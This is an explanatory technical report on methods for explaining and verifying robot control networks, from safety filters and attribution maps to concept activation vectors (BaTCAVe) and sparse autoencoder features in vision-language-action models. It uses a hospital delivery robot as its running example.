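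Their method starts with a model of the world that lists the possible situations, the available actions and the probability of each outcome. For each action, a program calculates the probability of breaking a safety rule within h steps, assuming that the robot takes the safest actions afterwards:

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · risk(s′, h − 1)

Here s is the present situation, a is the action, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′. Suppose that if the delivery robot keeps its speed, there is a 90% chance of a situation with a risk of 0.01 and a 10% chance that a nurse steps out, which raises the risk to 0.3. The action's total risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.039. If the hospital allows a risk of at most 0.02, the filter blocks the action.

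The first tree classifies the situation as safe if every action is acceptable, critical if only some are, dangerous if none are, and unsafe if the robot has already broken the rule. In a dangerous situation, the filter allows only the least risky action. A second tree shows which actions the filter allows and why, and a third traces what could happen after a blocked action. In one example, a vehicle is four metres from an object. The first tree classifies this as critical because the distance is between three and ten metres. The second shows that the filter allows only braking because the distance is less than five metres. The third shows that if the vehicle kept its speed for one more step and then braked, it would still hit the object.

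Rieder and colleagues tested the method on icy grids with holes, simulated motorway driving and an aircraft that has to follow a taxiway's centreline. Their results for the last two were:

| Task | Entries in the filter's table | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the first tree | Average nodes in the second tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
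| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, version 1 | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing, version 2 | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Splitting up the tree reduces the number of nodes most for the most complex motorway task, although 57 nodes are still a lot to read. It achieves little where a single tree is already small. The first tree matches the filter's classification of every situation in the model, so it avoids the problem of a copied policy disagreeing with the original. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by the number of nodes and have not yet tested the trees on users.

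The method does not explain why the network chose one permitted action over another. It also needs a list of situations and works best when people supply useful quantities, such as the distance to the nearest hole. In the new wing, a filter that gets its distances from a laser scanner would slow the robot even when the camera network missed a nurse, but a filter that relied on the same camera network would miss the nurse too.

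### Learning rules from a robot's behaviour

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) derives logical rules from recorded behaviour. People first supply the vocabulary, such as "person ahead" and "door opening", and a program then searches for rules that fit the recorded actions. A rule for the delivery robot might be "slow down if a person is ahead and closer than two metres".

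Veronese and colleagues also propose metrics for such rules. The activation rate measures how well the rules match the robot's actual behaviour, feature coverage measures how much each named feature contributes, and two distances measure how far two sets of rules differ in wording and in meaning. They apply these metrics to a single-agent intersection task, a cooperative warehouse task and a game between opponents.

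An assessor could look at the activation rate for "slow" separately, so that thousands of correct predictions for an empty corridor would not hide errors near people. The assessor could also use the distances to check whether a software update has changed the rules. But the rules can use only the terms in their vocabulary. If nobody includes "reflection on the floor", the program cannot produce a rule about reflections and may instead find one about people that fits the old wing equally well.

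### Exact explanations and formal proof

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong applies to simplified copies of a whole network, but an explanation of one decision can be exact. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) shows how to extract one from networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each unit is either on, with a positive output, or off, with an output of zero. As long as the same units stay on, the network reduces to a linear formula. The network therefore divides its inputs into regions with flat boundaries and applies one formula in each.

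A tiny network with two units shows how this works. Its inputs are the distance d to the nearest obstacle in metres and the brightness b of the corridor, from 0 to 1. The robot slows if this score is greater than 1:

score = max(0, 3 − d) + 2 · max(0, b − 0.5)

At d = 2 and b = 0.7, the score is 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, so the robot slows. Both units are on, so d < 3 and b > 0.5. In this region the score equals 2 − d + 2b, which is greater than 1 when d < 1 + 2b. The method then removes the condition d < 3 as unnecessary, because b is never more than 1 and d < 1 + 2b therefore guarantees it. The remaining explanation is "The robot slowed because b > 0.5 and d < 1 + 2b."

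This explanation is exact, and it reveals a flaw. The robot slows for obstacles up to 2.4 metres away at a brightness of 0.7, but only up to 2 metres away in a dim corridor.

The method can also explain why the robot didn't keep its speed. If the robot would have kept its speed for other inputs in the same region, the explanation compares the scores of the two actions. Otherwise, the program switches units on or off, first one at a time, then two at a time, and so on, until it finds a region where the robot would keep its speed. It then reports the conditions that separate the two regions.

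The main obstacle is the amount of computation. A "why" explanation requires solving roughly one optimisation problem per unit, but a "why not" explanation for n units requires searching through 2ⁿ patterns in the worst case. Woods and colleagues expect most searches to end much sooner, but they report no experiments. Their method covers only networks made of plain linear layers and ReLU, so it does not yet apply to the convolutional networks often used to process camera images. The explanations can also become too long to read. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, and a single condition might involve all of them.

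Formal verification uses the same geometry to prove that a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated range. For the tiny network, a program could prove that the robot slows for every obstacle within 1.9 metres at any brightness, because the score is always at least 1.1. Testing could not cover all those inputs. If an engineer asked for the same guarantee up to 2.2 metres, the proof would fail, and the program could give her a counterexample, such as d = 2.2 and b = 0.4.

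The proof for 1.9 metres does not explain the robot's behaviour. It holds even though the robot responds to brightness, and an assessor who read only the result would not learn about that response. The proof also assumes the measured distance is correct, so it does not cover cases where the scanner misses someone.

Cameras make it harder to state what to prove, because nobody can define the set of all images that contain a nurse. Engineers can instead prove that small changes to the pixels of one recorded image do not alter the robot's action, but this proof does not cover replacing a polished floor with carpet, which changes large parts of the image. Proofs about protective filters are similarly limited. If they assume that people walk at no more than 1.4 metres per second, they do not cover a child who runs faster.

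### Making the decision

The maker should first consider how much harm an error could do. Testing alone is reasonable only if even the worst error would do little harm, and Robbins warns that this is very hard to establish.

When an error could injure someone, the choice depends partly on whether people can write the hazard as a rule about quantities that a sensor measures directly. For the delivery robot, the rule could be "Drive at no more than 0.3 metres per second when anything is within two metres ahead." The maker can keep the network for finding a way through the corridor and enforce the rule with a readable filter and a longer-range scanner. Explanations of the network would then help engineers choose further tests and repair faults, but people's safety would not depend on whether those explanations were true.

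Some hazards have no such rule. For example, a robot might have to keep clear of patients who look about to fall, which it could judge only from camera images. In that case the maker has to explain the network and confirm the explanation with tests, or leave that task to staff.

| Size of input | Cost of an error | Can people write the hazard as a rule? | Choice | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few named readings | High | Yes | Readable policy, or a small network with a formal proof that it follows the rule | Limiting speed near obstacles |
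| A few named readings | High | No | Readable policy that experts review, with tests in each building | Choosing how closely to follow a patient who walks with a frame |
| Camera images | High | Yes | Network inside a readable filter that has its own sensor | Driving along a ward corridor |
| Camera images | High | No | Explained network, only where tests confirm the explanation; otherwise no deployment | Keeping clear of a patient who looks about to fall |
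| Either | Low | Yes or no | Testing alone | Choosing between two equally safe parking bays |

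## Testing which inputs and concepts change a robot's action

A maker that keeps a black-box network on its robot has to find out what the network responds to. When the delivery robot slows for a nurse in a dark blue uniform, an engineer can ask which pixels affected its speed, how little the scene would have to change for the robot to keep going, or whether dark objects make it slow in general. Researchers have developed a separate method for each question. Every method returns an answer even when the network relies on the wrong cue, so the engineer needs to know what each one measures.

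### Attribution maps

An attribution method scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. For images, engineers usually display these scores as a heat map.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, describe a method for convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a feature map A, a coarse grid of activations that are high where the filter's pattern appears. Grad-CAM calculates how much the output would change if the activations in feature map k rose slightly, and averages this over the grid to get a weight αₖ. It then adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

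heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Suppose the output is the amount by which the robot slows, and there are two feature maps with weights 0.5 and −0.2. In the grid cell over the nurse's legs, the activations are 4 and 1, so the total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and the cell lights up. In a cell over a window, the activations are 0 and 3, which gives a negative total, −0.6, so the cell stays blank. The window makes the robot slow less, but an engineer investigating a late slowdown would not learn this from the heat map.

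The map is also coarse. For AlexNet, the network on Sagar and colleagues' wheeled robot, it has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers about 46 by 34 pixels of a 640 by 480 pixel image. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that such a map can show where a cat is without showing why the network classifies it as a tiger cat.

Integrated gradients work at the level of single pixels. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that a gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change, can be zero even where an input matters. If the robot has already slowed as much as it can, making the nurse slightly easier to see changes nothing. Their method therefore compares the image x with a baseline x′, often a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between them:

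attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output and i is one pixel value. The attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. If the robot slows by 0.6 metres per second for the real image and not at all for the black baseline, the pixels' attributions add up to 0.6.

The baseline can hide the cue an engineer is looking for. With a black baseline, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for every black pixel, so black shoes get an attribution of zero even if they are the reason the robot slowed. A white baseline would fix this for the shoes but cause the same problem for a white uniform.

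*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines an input's SHAP contribution as the average change in the output when that input is added to those already present, over all possible orders of adding the inputs one at a time. Suppose the robot slows by 0.6 metres per second only when the image contains both a person and a floor mat. If the person is added first, the robot slows only when the mat is added, so SHAP credits the mat with the full 0.6. In the opposite order, it credits the person, so the average contribution is 0.3 each.

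A second robot that slowed by 0.3 for a person and by another 0.3 for a mat would get the same SHAP values for this image, so an assessor could not tell the two robots apart from those values alone. But in a corridor with a person and no mat, the second robot would slow by 0.3 and the first would not slow at all.

Exact SHAP values take too long to compute for large inputs, so programs often treat the inputs as independent and fill in missing ones from other recordings. In a corridor where motion sensors switch on the lights, this produces images of people in the dark, which were rare in the network's training data. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such unfamiliar combinations distort the results. They also show that integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. For example, the output might be the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients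 then give all the credit to the input of 1, whereas Shapley values, which average over the orders in which inputs can be added, give half to each. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

As Sagar and colleagues objected, none of these methods can show which property of a highlighted object mattered. If a method highlights the nurse's uniform, for example, the network might have used its colour, its brightness, her outline, or her distance, which is indicated by how much of the image the uniform fills. On Sagar and colleagues' wheeled robot, common attribution methods highlighted the orange box but did not reveal which of its attributes the network used.

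People also misread the maps. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained networks on pictures of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with captions printed on them. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, which showed whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. Finally, they showed heat maps to 50 people and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the network. People answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

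### The smallest change that alters the action

An engineer can avoid the ambiguity of pixels by describing the scene in named factors and changing them one at a time. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this for policies that choose from a fixed list of actions. It measures the distance between two situations by adding up the differences in their numerical factors, such as position, and adding one for each categorical factor that differs, such as the destination.

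The program starts from the situation it has to explain and checks every situation one step away. If the policy chooses the same action in one of these, the program adds that situation to the "robustness region" and checks its neighbours too. If the action changes, the program records the situation and stops searching in that direction. The recorded situations nearest the starting point show the smallest changes that alter the action. The program runs the policy itself, so it cannot get the policy's action wrong, as an imitation tree can.

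Suppose the delivery robot slows for a nurse 1.5 metres away in a bright corridor. The engineer describes the scene by the nurse's distance, in steps of half a metre, and by whether the lights are on. The robot still slows when the nurse is 2 metres away but not at 2.5, so changing the action by moving the nurse takes two steps. Switching off the lights with the nurse still at 1.5 metres takes one step, and the robot then keeps its speed. The smallest change is therefore to the lighting, which is a serious warning that the robot may not slow for people in the dark.

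However, the result depends on the engineer's choice of steps. If distance were measured in steps of one metre, moving the nurse to 2.5 metres would take one step, the same as changing the lighting. Elashkin and Grumberg accept that different descriptions of a scene give different distances. An engineer should therefore look at every change that alters the action, not only the smallest.

STACHE was tested on a simulated taxi that moves on a grid of 25 squares. In one situation, the taxi stood next to its passenger. An untrained policy tried to drive into a wall, and its robustness region contained nine unrelated situations. The trained policy picked up the passenger, and its region contained three situations that differed only in the destination, which does not matter for the pickup. In another situation, the taxi had to drive south to reach the passenger. A half-trained policy drove north,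 and its region contained only one situation. The fully trained policy drove south, and its region contained 125 situations.

A large region is good for some actions and bad for others. The delivery robot should keep slowing when the nurse's clothes, the lights or the floor change, but stop slowing when she leaves. In a small grid world, the method also found a policy that moved forward in only two neighbouring situations and turned in almost any other. The policy's overall score did not show this weakness.

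A hospital corridor is much harder to search than a grid of 25 squares. STACHE assumes that the factors take discrete values and that the policy always chooses the same action in the same situation. The second assumption is false for VLAs that generate each action from random numbers. If the policy takes camera images as input, someone must also render each situation, such as "nurse at 1.5 metres, lights off", in a simulator or stage it. Like the rules of Veronese and colleagues, the search covers only what people thought to list.

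### Turning a concept into a direction

Some properties, such as "dark", are easier to define by example than as a factor with steps. Kim and colleagues introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) for such properties. To test whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, they collect striped pictures and random pictures, and record the activations that each set produces in one layer. A simple program then finds a flat boundary between the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the activations of the striped pictures.

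The next step is to calculate, for each of a set of zebra pictures, whether a tiny move in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of pictures for which it would. Since even two random sets of pictures yield a direction, Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times with different random pictures and discard a concept if its scores do not differ significantly from 0.5. In the experiment with printed captions, the TCAV scores closely matched what the networks relied on, whereas the heat maps had misled people.

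TCAV explains labels such as "zebra" rather than speeds and angles, and it does not measure how far an individual score can be trusted. Sagar and colleagues developed Bayesian testing with concept activation vectors (BaTCAVe) to address both problems.

### How BaTCAVe calculates a score

The user first defines an input concept and an action concept. An input concept is a set of examples, such as images of dark objects, and a contrasting set, such as images of light ones. An action concept is a rule about the network's output, such as "the commanded speed is below 0.3 metres per second" for the delivery robot. The user then chooses inputs for testing the behaviour this rule describes.

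The program feeds both sets of examples through the network up to a chosen layer and looks for a boundary between their activations. With limited examples, many boundaries separate the sets about equally well, so BaTCAVe estimates a probability distribution over directions instead of choosing one. It starts from a normal distribution and gives more weight to directions that sort the examples correctly. The exact distribution has no simple formula, so the program approximates it with variational inference and draws R sample directions from the approximation.

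For each test input x, the program calculates the gradient g(x), which states how the selected output would change if each activation in the layer rose slightly. It multiplies this gradient by a sampled direction v. A positive product means that moving the activations towards the concept would strengthen the action. With P test inputs, the mean score is the share of positive products:

mean score = (1 / RP) Σₚ Σᵣ 1[g(xₚ) · vᵣ > 0]

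The bracket counts as 1 if the product is positive and as 0 otherwise. As an example, take a layer with only two activations, four images in which the delivery robot slows, and five sampled directions for "dark object". The output is the amount of slowing:

| Image and its gradient | v₁ = (1, 0) | v₂ = (1, 0.5) | v₃ = (1, −0.5) | v₄ = (0.5, 1) | v₅ = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (2, 1) | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
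| B: (1, −1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| C: (1, 3) | 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | −2 |
| D: (1, −3) | 1 | −0.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 4 |

Of the 20 products, 15 are positive, so the score is 15/20 = 0.75. The scores for the five directions are 1, 0.75, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.75, with a standard deviation of about 0.16, so the result is 0.75 ± 0.16.

A product of 0.5 counts as much as one of 4, so a concept with a tiny but consistent effect can score 1. A score of 0.75 therefore does not mean that darkness causes 75% of the slowing. A score near 0.5 suggests no consistent effect, and a score near 0 usually means that the concept weakens the action. A score of 0 for "person in a wheelchair" would be alarming, because it could mean that the delivery robot slows less the more the scene looks like one with a person in a wheelchair.

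### When to trust the score

Sagar and colleagues distinguish three cases by the boundary's accuracy on examples that the program did not use to find it, and by the uncertainty of the score.

If the boundary's accuracy is low, the score is meaningless. For example, a boundary that sorts dark from light images correctly only 55% of the time is hardly better than chance. The network may not represent darkness in that layer, or the examples may be poor.

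If accuracy is high but the score is very uncertain, such as 95% accuracy and a score of 0.6 ± 0.45, the explanation is imprecise. Many directions fit the examples but lead to conflicting conclusions about the action. The two sets may be too similar or, more likely, the test inputs may lack variety. The calculation does not show which is the cause, so the engineer has to improve both and try again.

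Sagar and colleagues consider the explanation highly trustworthy when the boundary is accurate and the score has low uncertainty, such as 95% and 0.9 ± 0.05. That judgement depends on whether the examples represent the labelled concept. If all the pictures labelled "person" come from brightly lit corridors, the direction may stand for brightness. More such pictures would make the boundary more accurate and the score less uncertain, so the engineer would become more confident in the wrong explanation.

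### The wheeled robot and the orange box

The wheeled robot that had learned darkness instead of orange, a JetBot, used a version of AlexNet pretrained on other images. When Sagar and colleagues retrained the whole network, darkness scored higher than orange. Retraining only the last layer made orange more prominent than darkness, as they had intended.

This comparison is useful to engineers because it suggests a repair. They also found that the score rose with the concept of distance to the obstacle. Random colour changes and rotations of the training images altered the importance of darkness only when they retrained the whole network. They found no sign that a second set of networks, trained with a variety of obstacles, distinguished dark from light.

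The evidence for darkness has a weakness, however. The contrasting set for dark objects contained light objects, while the set for orange contained images with a random colour in every pixel. The two scores are therefore not directly comparable, and the property with the higher score may not be the more important one. Measuring how the network's confidence changes with the brightness of the box gives better evidence, but darkening an orange box also makes it look less orange. Testers could separate the two properties by showing the robot a dark blue box and a pale orange one.

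The survey in which many engineering students guessed orange shows that people can misjudge a network from its training images. But the students had no BaTCAVe scores, so the survey did not test whether the scores would have helped them.

### Simulated arms and a simulated car

The tests on arms took place in a simulator. A Panda arm learned from human demonstrations to lift a cube, to pick up a can and place it elsewhere, and to fit a nut onto a peg. Its network received numbers rather than images. To create examples of the concept "object", Sagar and colleagues kept the numbers that described the object and replaced all the others with random values. For lifting the cube, the scores included these:

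| Input | Movement along x | Movement along z (vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.84 ± 0.31 | 0.98 ± 0.10 |
| Position of the gripper | 0.42 ± 0.40 | 0.99 ± 0.04 |
| Orientation of the gripper | 0.42 ± 0.49 | 0.42 ± 0.49 |
| Opening of the gripper | 0.42 ± 0.49 | 0.39 ± 0.48 |

The vertical scores make sense, since an arm needs the positions of the cube and its own gripper to lift anything. The object score for movement along x is less certain. The entries of 0.42 ± 0.49 provide almost no information, because the standard deviation is close to 0.5, the maximum for numbers between 0 and 1, so some of the sampled directions gave scores close to 1 and the rest gave scores close to 0.

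The full results also contain an error. For tilting the gripper while lifting the cube, they list the score for its position as 0.28 ± 0.73, which is impossible. An assessor would need to recalculate such a table before relying on it.

In a version of the task with a camera and written instructions, the scores for image concepts were highly uncertain. This is discouraging for the delivery robot, which depends on its camera. The verb in the instruction mattered most while the arm was lifting the cube.

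The last experiment used a simulated car that learned to steer by trial and error. Sagar and colleagues tested shades of black (the road), green, and orange (the traffic cones). Once, when the car was pointing off the road, the score for black rose as it steered back. They conclude that the car recovered by focusing on the road, but the rise and the recovery might only have coincided. The score for black was only 1.03 to 1.05 times that for green, and random images scored 1.93 times as high as cones.

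They also used the scores to locate a fault. The score was 0 in the last layer that processes images and 0.822 in the last layer that chooses actions, so they concluded that the errors did not start in the image layers and that the policy needed more training. Retraining only the later layers and measuring the steering would have tested this directly.

### From small robots to approval

These experiments used simulated arms, a simulated car and a small robot with two outputs, so they do not show that BaTCAVe works on a VLA with billions of parameters. Sagar and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee an explanation, because its quality depends on which concepts people try. Testing only "orange", for example, would have missed the darkness. Small objects are also difficult. Distant cones filled so few pixels that the examples looked much like random images, and a nurse at the far end of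 a corridor could cause the same problem.

They propose that users choose thresholds according to the risk. An engineer debugging an arm on an assembly line could be lenient, while a legislative body approving an autonomous vehicle should be strict. But they suggest no values, and the choice can change whether a score passes. If an assessor required a score to be above 0.5 after subtracting one standard deviation, the object score for movement along x would just pass, at 0.84 − 0.31 = 0.53. If the assessor subtracted two, it would fail, at 0.22. The vertical score of 0.98 ± 0.10 would pass both tests.

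A hospital could choose its threshold by training several networks with known shortcuts, such as slowing only for dark clothes, and checking which threshold values allow it to detect these shortcuts. It would still need to check the explanation separately on the robot it intends to buy.

### What later work has added

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) show that concept vectors can mislead in several ways. A vector can mix the intended concept with related ones. It can also depend on where the concept appears in the image, so a vector for "person" might stand for "person on the left". Vectors for the same concept from different layers can affect the output differently, which further weakens the diagnosis of the simulated car. The researchers recommend testing several layers, comparing the vectors of related concepts, and checking whether position matters.

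Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, warn that a vector can depend strongly on the contrasting examples, which are a rather arbitrary set. They also demonstrate an attack that manipulates a vector to raise or lower its scores. A robot maker could do something similar by choosing convenient examples, so the assessor should select them, or at least repeat the test with a new set.

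Using more examples makes the concept vector more stable. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) found that the vector's variance falls roughly as 1/N for N random examples, so four times as many examples halve the standard deviation. But *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ordinary TCAV score can remain unstable even with many examples. If a concept has almost no effect, the products are close to zero and tiny errors flip their signs.

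The new method replaces each yes-or-no vote with a probability. Suppose two images give products of 0.1 and 1.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Ordinary TCAV counts both as 1. The new method divides each product by its standard deviation and converts the result into the probability that the true effect is positive. This probability is 0.58 for the first image and over 0.99 for the second. BaTCAVe's mean score also reflects uncertainty, because it averages the votes of many directions, but it still ignores the size of the effect.

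In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined whether information that a network contains also controls the robot. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two models that also learn to predict future camera images. They kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object within the robot's reach. In simulation, the robots went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, depending on the model, and for the newly named one in at most 13%. On physical robots, π0.5 picked up the original object in 74.2% of trials and the requested one in 5.8%.

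The activations of both VLAs still encoded the new instruction, since simple linear classifiers could read the name of the requested object from them almost perfectly. In BaTCAVe's terms, the accuracy would be high, although the concept did not determine which object the robot took. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models infer the task from the scene because robot datasets often pair each scene with a single task.

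Unlike such classifiers, BaTCAVe measures the effect on the output, but only for a tiny change in the activations. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, new instructions changed the actions predicted partway through the calculation, yet the arm usually still went to the old object. A concept can thus shift the output in the right direction, but too little to change what the robot does. For the delivery robot, a high score for "person" would be a reason to measure its speed in staged approaches with and without a person, keeping the lighting and floor the same.

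Other researchers are trying to rely less on concepts that people choose in advance. *ConEx* (2026) describes a method that discovers concepts in images automatically, builds a vector for each from the difference between average activations, and uses the vectors to produce heat maps. Another approach is to learn separate features from the activations and name them afterwards, as *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* does for π0.5 on a physical arm.

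## Reading the internal features of a robot's network

Concept activation vectors test only the properties that people think to try. To find others, researchers can use a program to split the network's activations into recurring patterns, called features, without choosing the properties in advance. They then work out what each feature stands for and test whether it affects the robot's movement.

### Why single neurons mix meanings

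A neuron is a unit that contributes one number to a layer's activations. A layer usually has to represent more things than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several of them. Researchers call this superposition.

Suppose a layer with only two neurons has to represent people, opening doors and floor mats. It could use (1, 0) for a person, (−0.5, 0.9) for a door and (−0.5, −0.9) for a mat. The first neuron responds to all three, and its value of −0.5 could mean a door or a mat. The two values together identify any one of the three when it is present alone. But if all three are present, their values add up to (0, 0), the same as for an empty corridor. Superposition works only because few of the things a network represents are present at once.

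### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of numbers f, one for each feature, and its decoder rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = c + f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + … + fₘuₘ

Each feature has a direction u, of length one, which the decoder adds in proportion to the feature's strength. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to make this sum as small as possible:

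‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the total strength of the active features. If λ is 0.1 and the rebuilt activation is exact, switching off a feature of strength 0.5 would reduce the penalty by 0.05 but add 0.25 to the error, so the feature stays on. Switching off a feature of strength 0.05 would reduce the penalty by 0.005 and add only 0.0025 to the error, so training switches it off. Most features are therefore zero for any given activation.

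*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, by Ahmed and colleagues, illustrates the result with six features. A robot arm is coming down to pick up a black bowl, and the encoder returns (0.8, 0, 1.2, 0, 0, 0.5):

| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Arm approaching the bowl | 0.8 |
| Gripper near the bowl | 0 |
| Gripper closing next | 1.2 |
| Bowl grasped | 0 |
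| Bowl lifted | 0 |
| Arm moving down next | 0.5 |

The gripper is about to close, but the feature for "gripper near the bowl" is inactive. Someone watching the arm would see the gripper close short of the bowl but couldn't tell whether the policy had misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too soon. The six numbers suggest that it closed the gripper too soon.

Real lists are much longer. For one 4,096-neuron layer of OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues used 16,384 features, of which about fifty were on at a time. On one set of tasks, these features left about a fifth of the variation in the activations unexplained, and this method cannot show what the policy does with that fifth.

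### From recorded runs to a tested name

Ahmed and colleagues call their method MIND. They first record the policy's activations as it runs, mostly in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks. At each time step, the network produces a separate activation for each token, which may be a patch of the camera image, a word of the instruction or a part of the upcoming action. They then fit the autoencoder to several million of these activations, without labels for what the robot was doing or whether it succeeded.

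Next, they name the features from a list of concepts fixed in advance. Some concepts describe the situation, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe the next action, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator records when each concept is true. A feature can take a concept's name if the feature has come on at least 50 times, the concept is true at least 90% of the times the feature is on, and the feature is on for at least 5% of the times the concept is true.

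Suppose a feature comes on 200 times, and the gripper closes next in 190 of those cases. That is 95%, so the feature passes the first threshold. If the gripper closes 1,000 times in total, the feature comes on before 19% of them, which passes the second threshold.

Under these thresholds, a feature that is on is good evidence that its concept is true. But the feature may miss up to 95% of the cases where the concept is true, so a feature that is off is weak evidence that the concept is false. If the delivery robot's "person ahead" feature were off, an assessor could not conclude that the network had failed to detect the person.

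The researchers then check each name on runs they did not use to choose it. For OpenVLA, these runs used eight new starting positions and one new task. The name has to pass the same thresholds again, in at least five runs, and no single run may supply more than half of the cases.

Finally, they force some of the features on. They hold a feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded strength for a whole run and watch where the arm goes. For comparison, they do the same with other features and with random directions.

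### The dispute over memorised features

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) changed robots' behaviour by altering internal directions in their networks linked to quantities such as speed, both in simulation and on a physical UR5 arm. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to π0.5 and OpenVLA. When they strengthened a feature that is normally active just before a grasp, the simulated arm hovered above the object without picking it up. When they strengthened a feature for carrying, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination.

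But they judged most of the features to be memorised, meaning that each responds to one recorded run, one scene or a narrow version of a task. A general feature in the delivery robot might activate whenever a person is ahead, in any corridor. A memorised one might do so only in the corridor outside the pharmacy, where the maker recorded most of its training runs. A robot that relied on the memorised feature might not slow for people anywhere else.

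Swann and colleagues labelled 30 features by hand for each training dataset and trained a simple classifier to sort the rest. The classifier used four measures, including the share of recorded runs in which a feature comes on and how often it comes on in each run. It labelled 97.4% of the features in π0.5's vision-language layers as memorised after training on LIBERO. The share was 89.2% after training on DROID, a more varied set of recordings from real robots, and 99.6% for OpenVLA.

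They acknowledge that these figures probably undercount general features. One feature responded to grasping lids of all kinds in different scenes, and was active in 116 of the 135 runs whose instructions mentioned a lid. The classifier still labelled it memorised, partly because few recordings involve lids. The classifier could also mislabel a feature for wheelchair users, whom the delivery robot rarely meets but must not hit. Researchers who reuse the four measures, as in *Beyond Task Success* (2026), need to check for the same bias.

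Ahmed and colleagues attribute the result to how Swann and colleagues fitted and named the features. In their main experiments, Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens of a time step, most of them image patches, into one activation. If a distant nurse affects 8 of 768 patches and the corridor fills the rest, averaging shrinks her contribution to about 1% of its size. Features fitted to such averages could easily track whole scenes. Swann and colleagues also tried keeping the words separate and found the features harder to interpret, but they still averaged the patches of each image.

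Ahmed and colleagues fitted features to individual tokens of OpenVLA and named them for decisions or situations. In each set of tasks, 15 to 31 features named for decisions and 13 to 28 named for situations had names that still fit at new starting positions. When they applied the same rule to single neurons, no neuron had a name that still fit.

This contradicts Swann and colleagues less than it seems to, because even the largest of these totals is under half a percent of the 16,384 features. Ahmed and colleagues have shown that general features exist and that a fixed rule can find them, but the remaining features may be memorised, or may respond to something that was not on the list of concepts. Their test was also fairly easy. Swann and colleagues note that two of the LIBERO task sets use one base scene for all ten tasks, so the "new" task took place at a familiar table.

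Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, replaced π0.5's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them while the simulated robot worked. The robot succeeded in 81% of runs when they kept the tokens separate and in 3% when they averaged them, although the averaged version captured over 95% of the variation. This supports Ahmed and colleagues' objection to averaging, at least for π0.5, but a smaller VLA, SmolVLA, did equally well either way.

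Grant and colleagues also recorded π0.5's activations during one task and inserted them while the robot faced a different scene. The robot followed the recorded path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated runs. In tests with a physical UR10e arm, they moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres, and the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. They conclude that VLAs replay movements tied to fixed positions, which would be consistent with memorisation. However, they had overwritten the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, which left the new scene almost no way to influence the arm. Without the inserted activations, the same policy reached for the object in its new position.

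In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found signs that tasks share features. They looked for features whose strength changes at key moments in the arm's path, such as a grasp or a release. Switching off one such feature in OpenVLA cut its success rate from 68% to 49% on average, while switching off random ones made almost no difference. In a separate test, switching off features selected for one task did about as much damage to a different task as to the original one, 17.3 percentage points against 17.8. If those features had been memorised from one task, switching them off should have damaged mainly that task.

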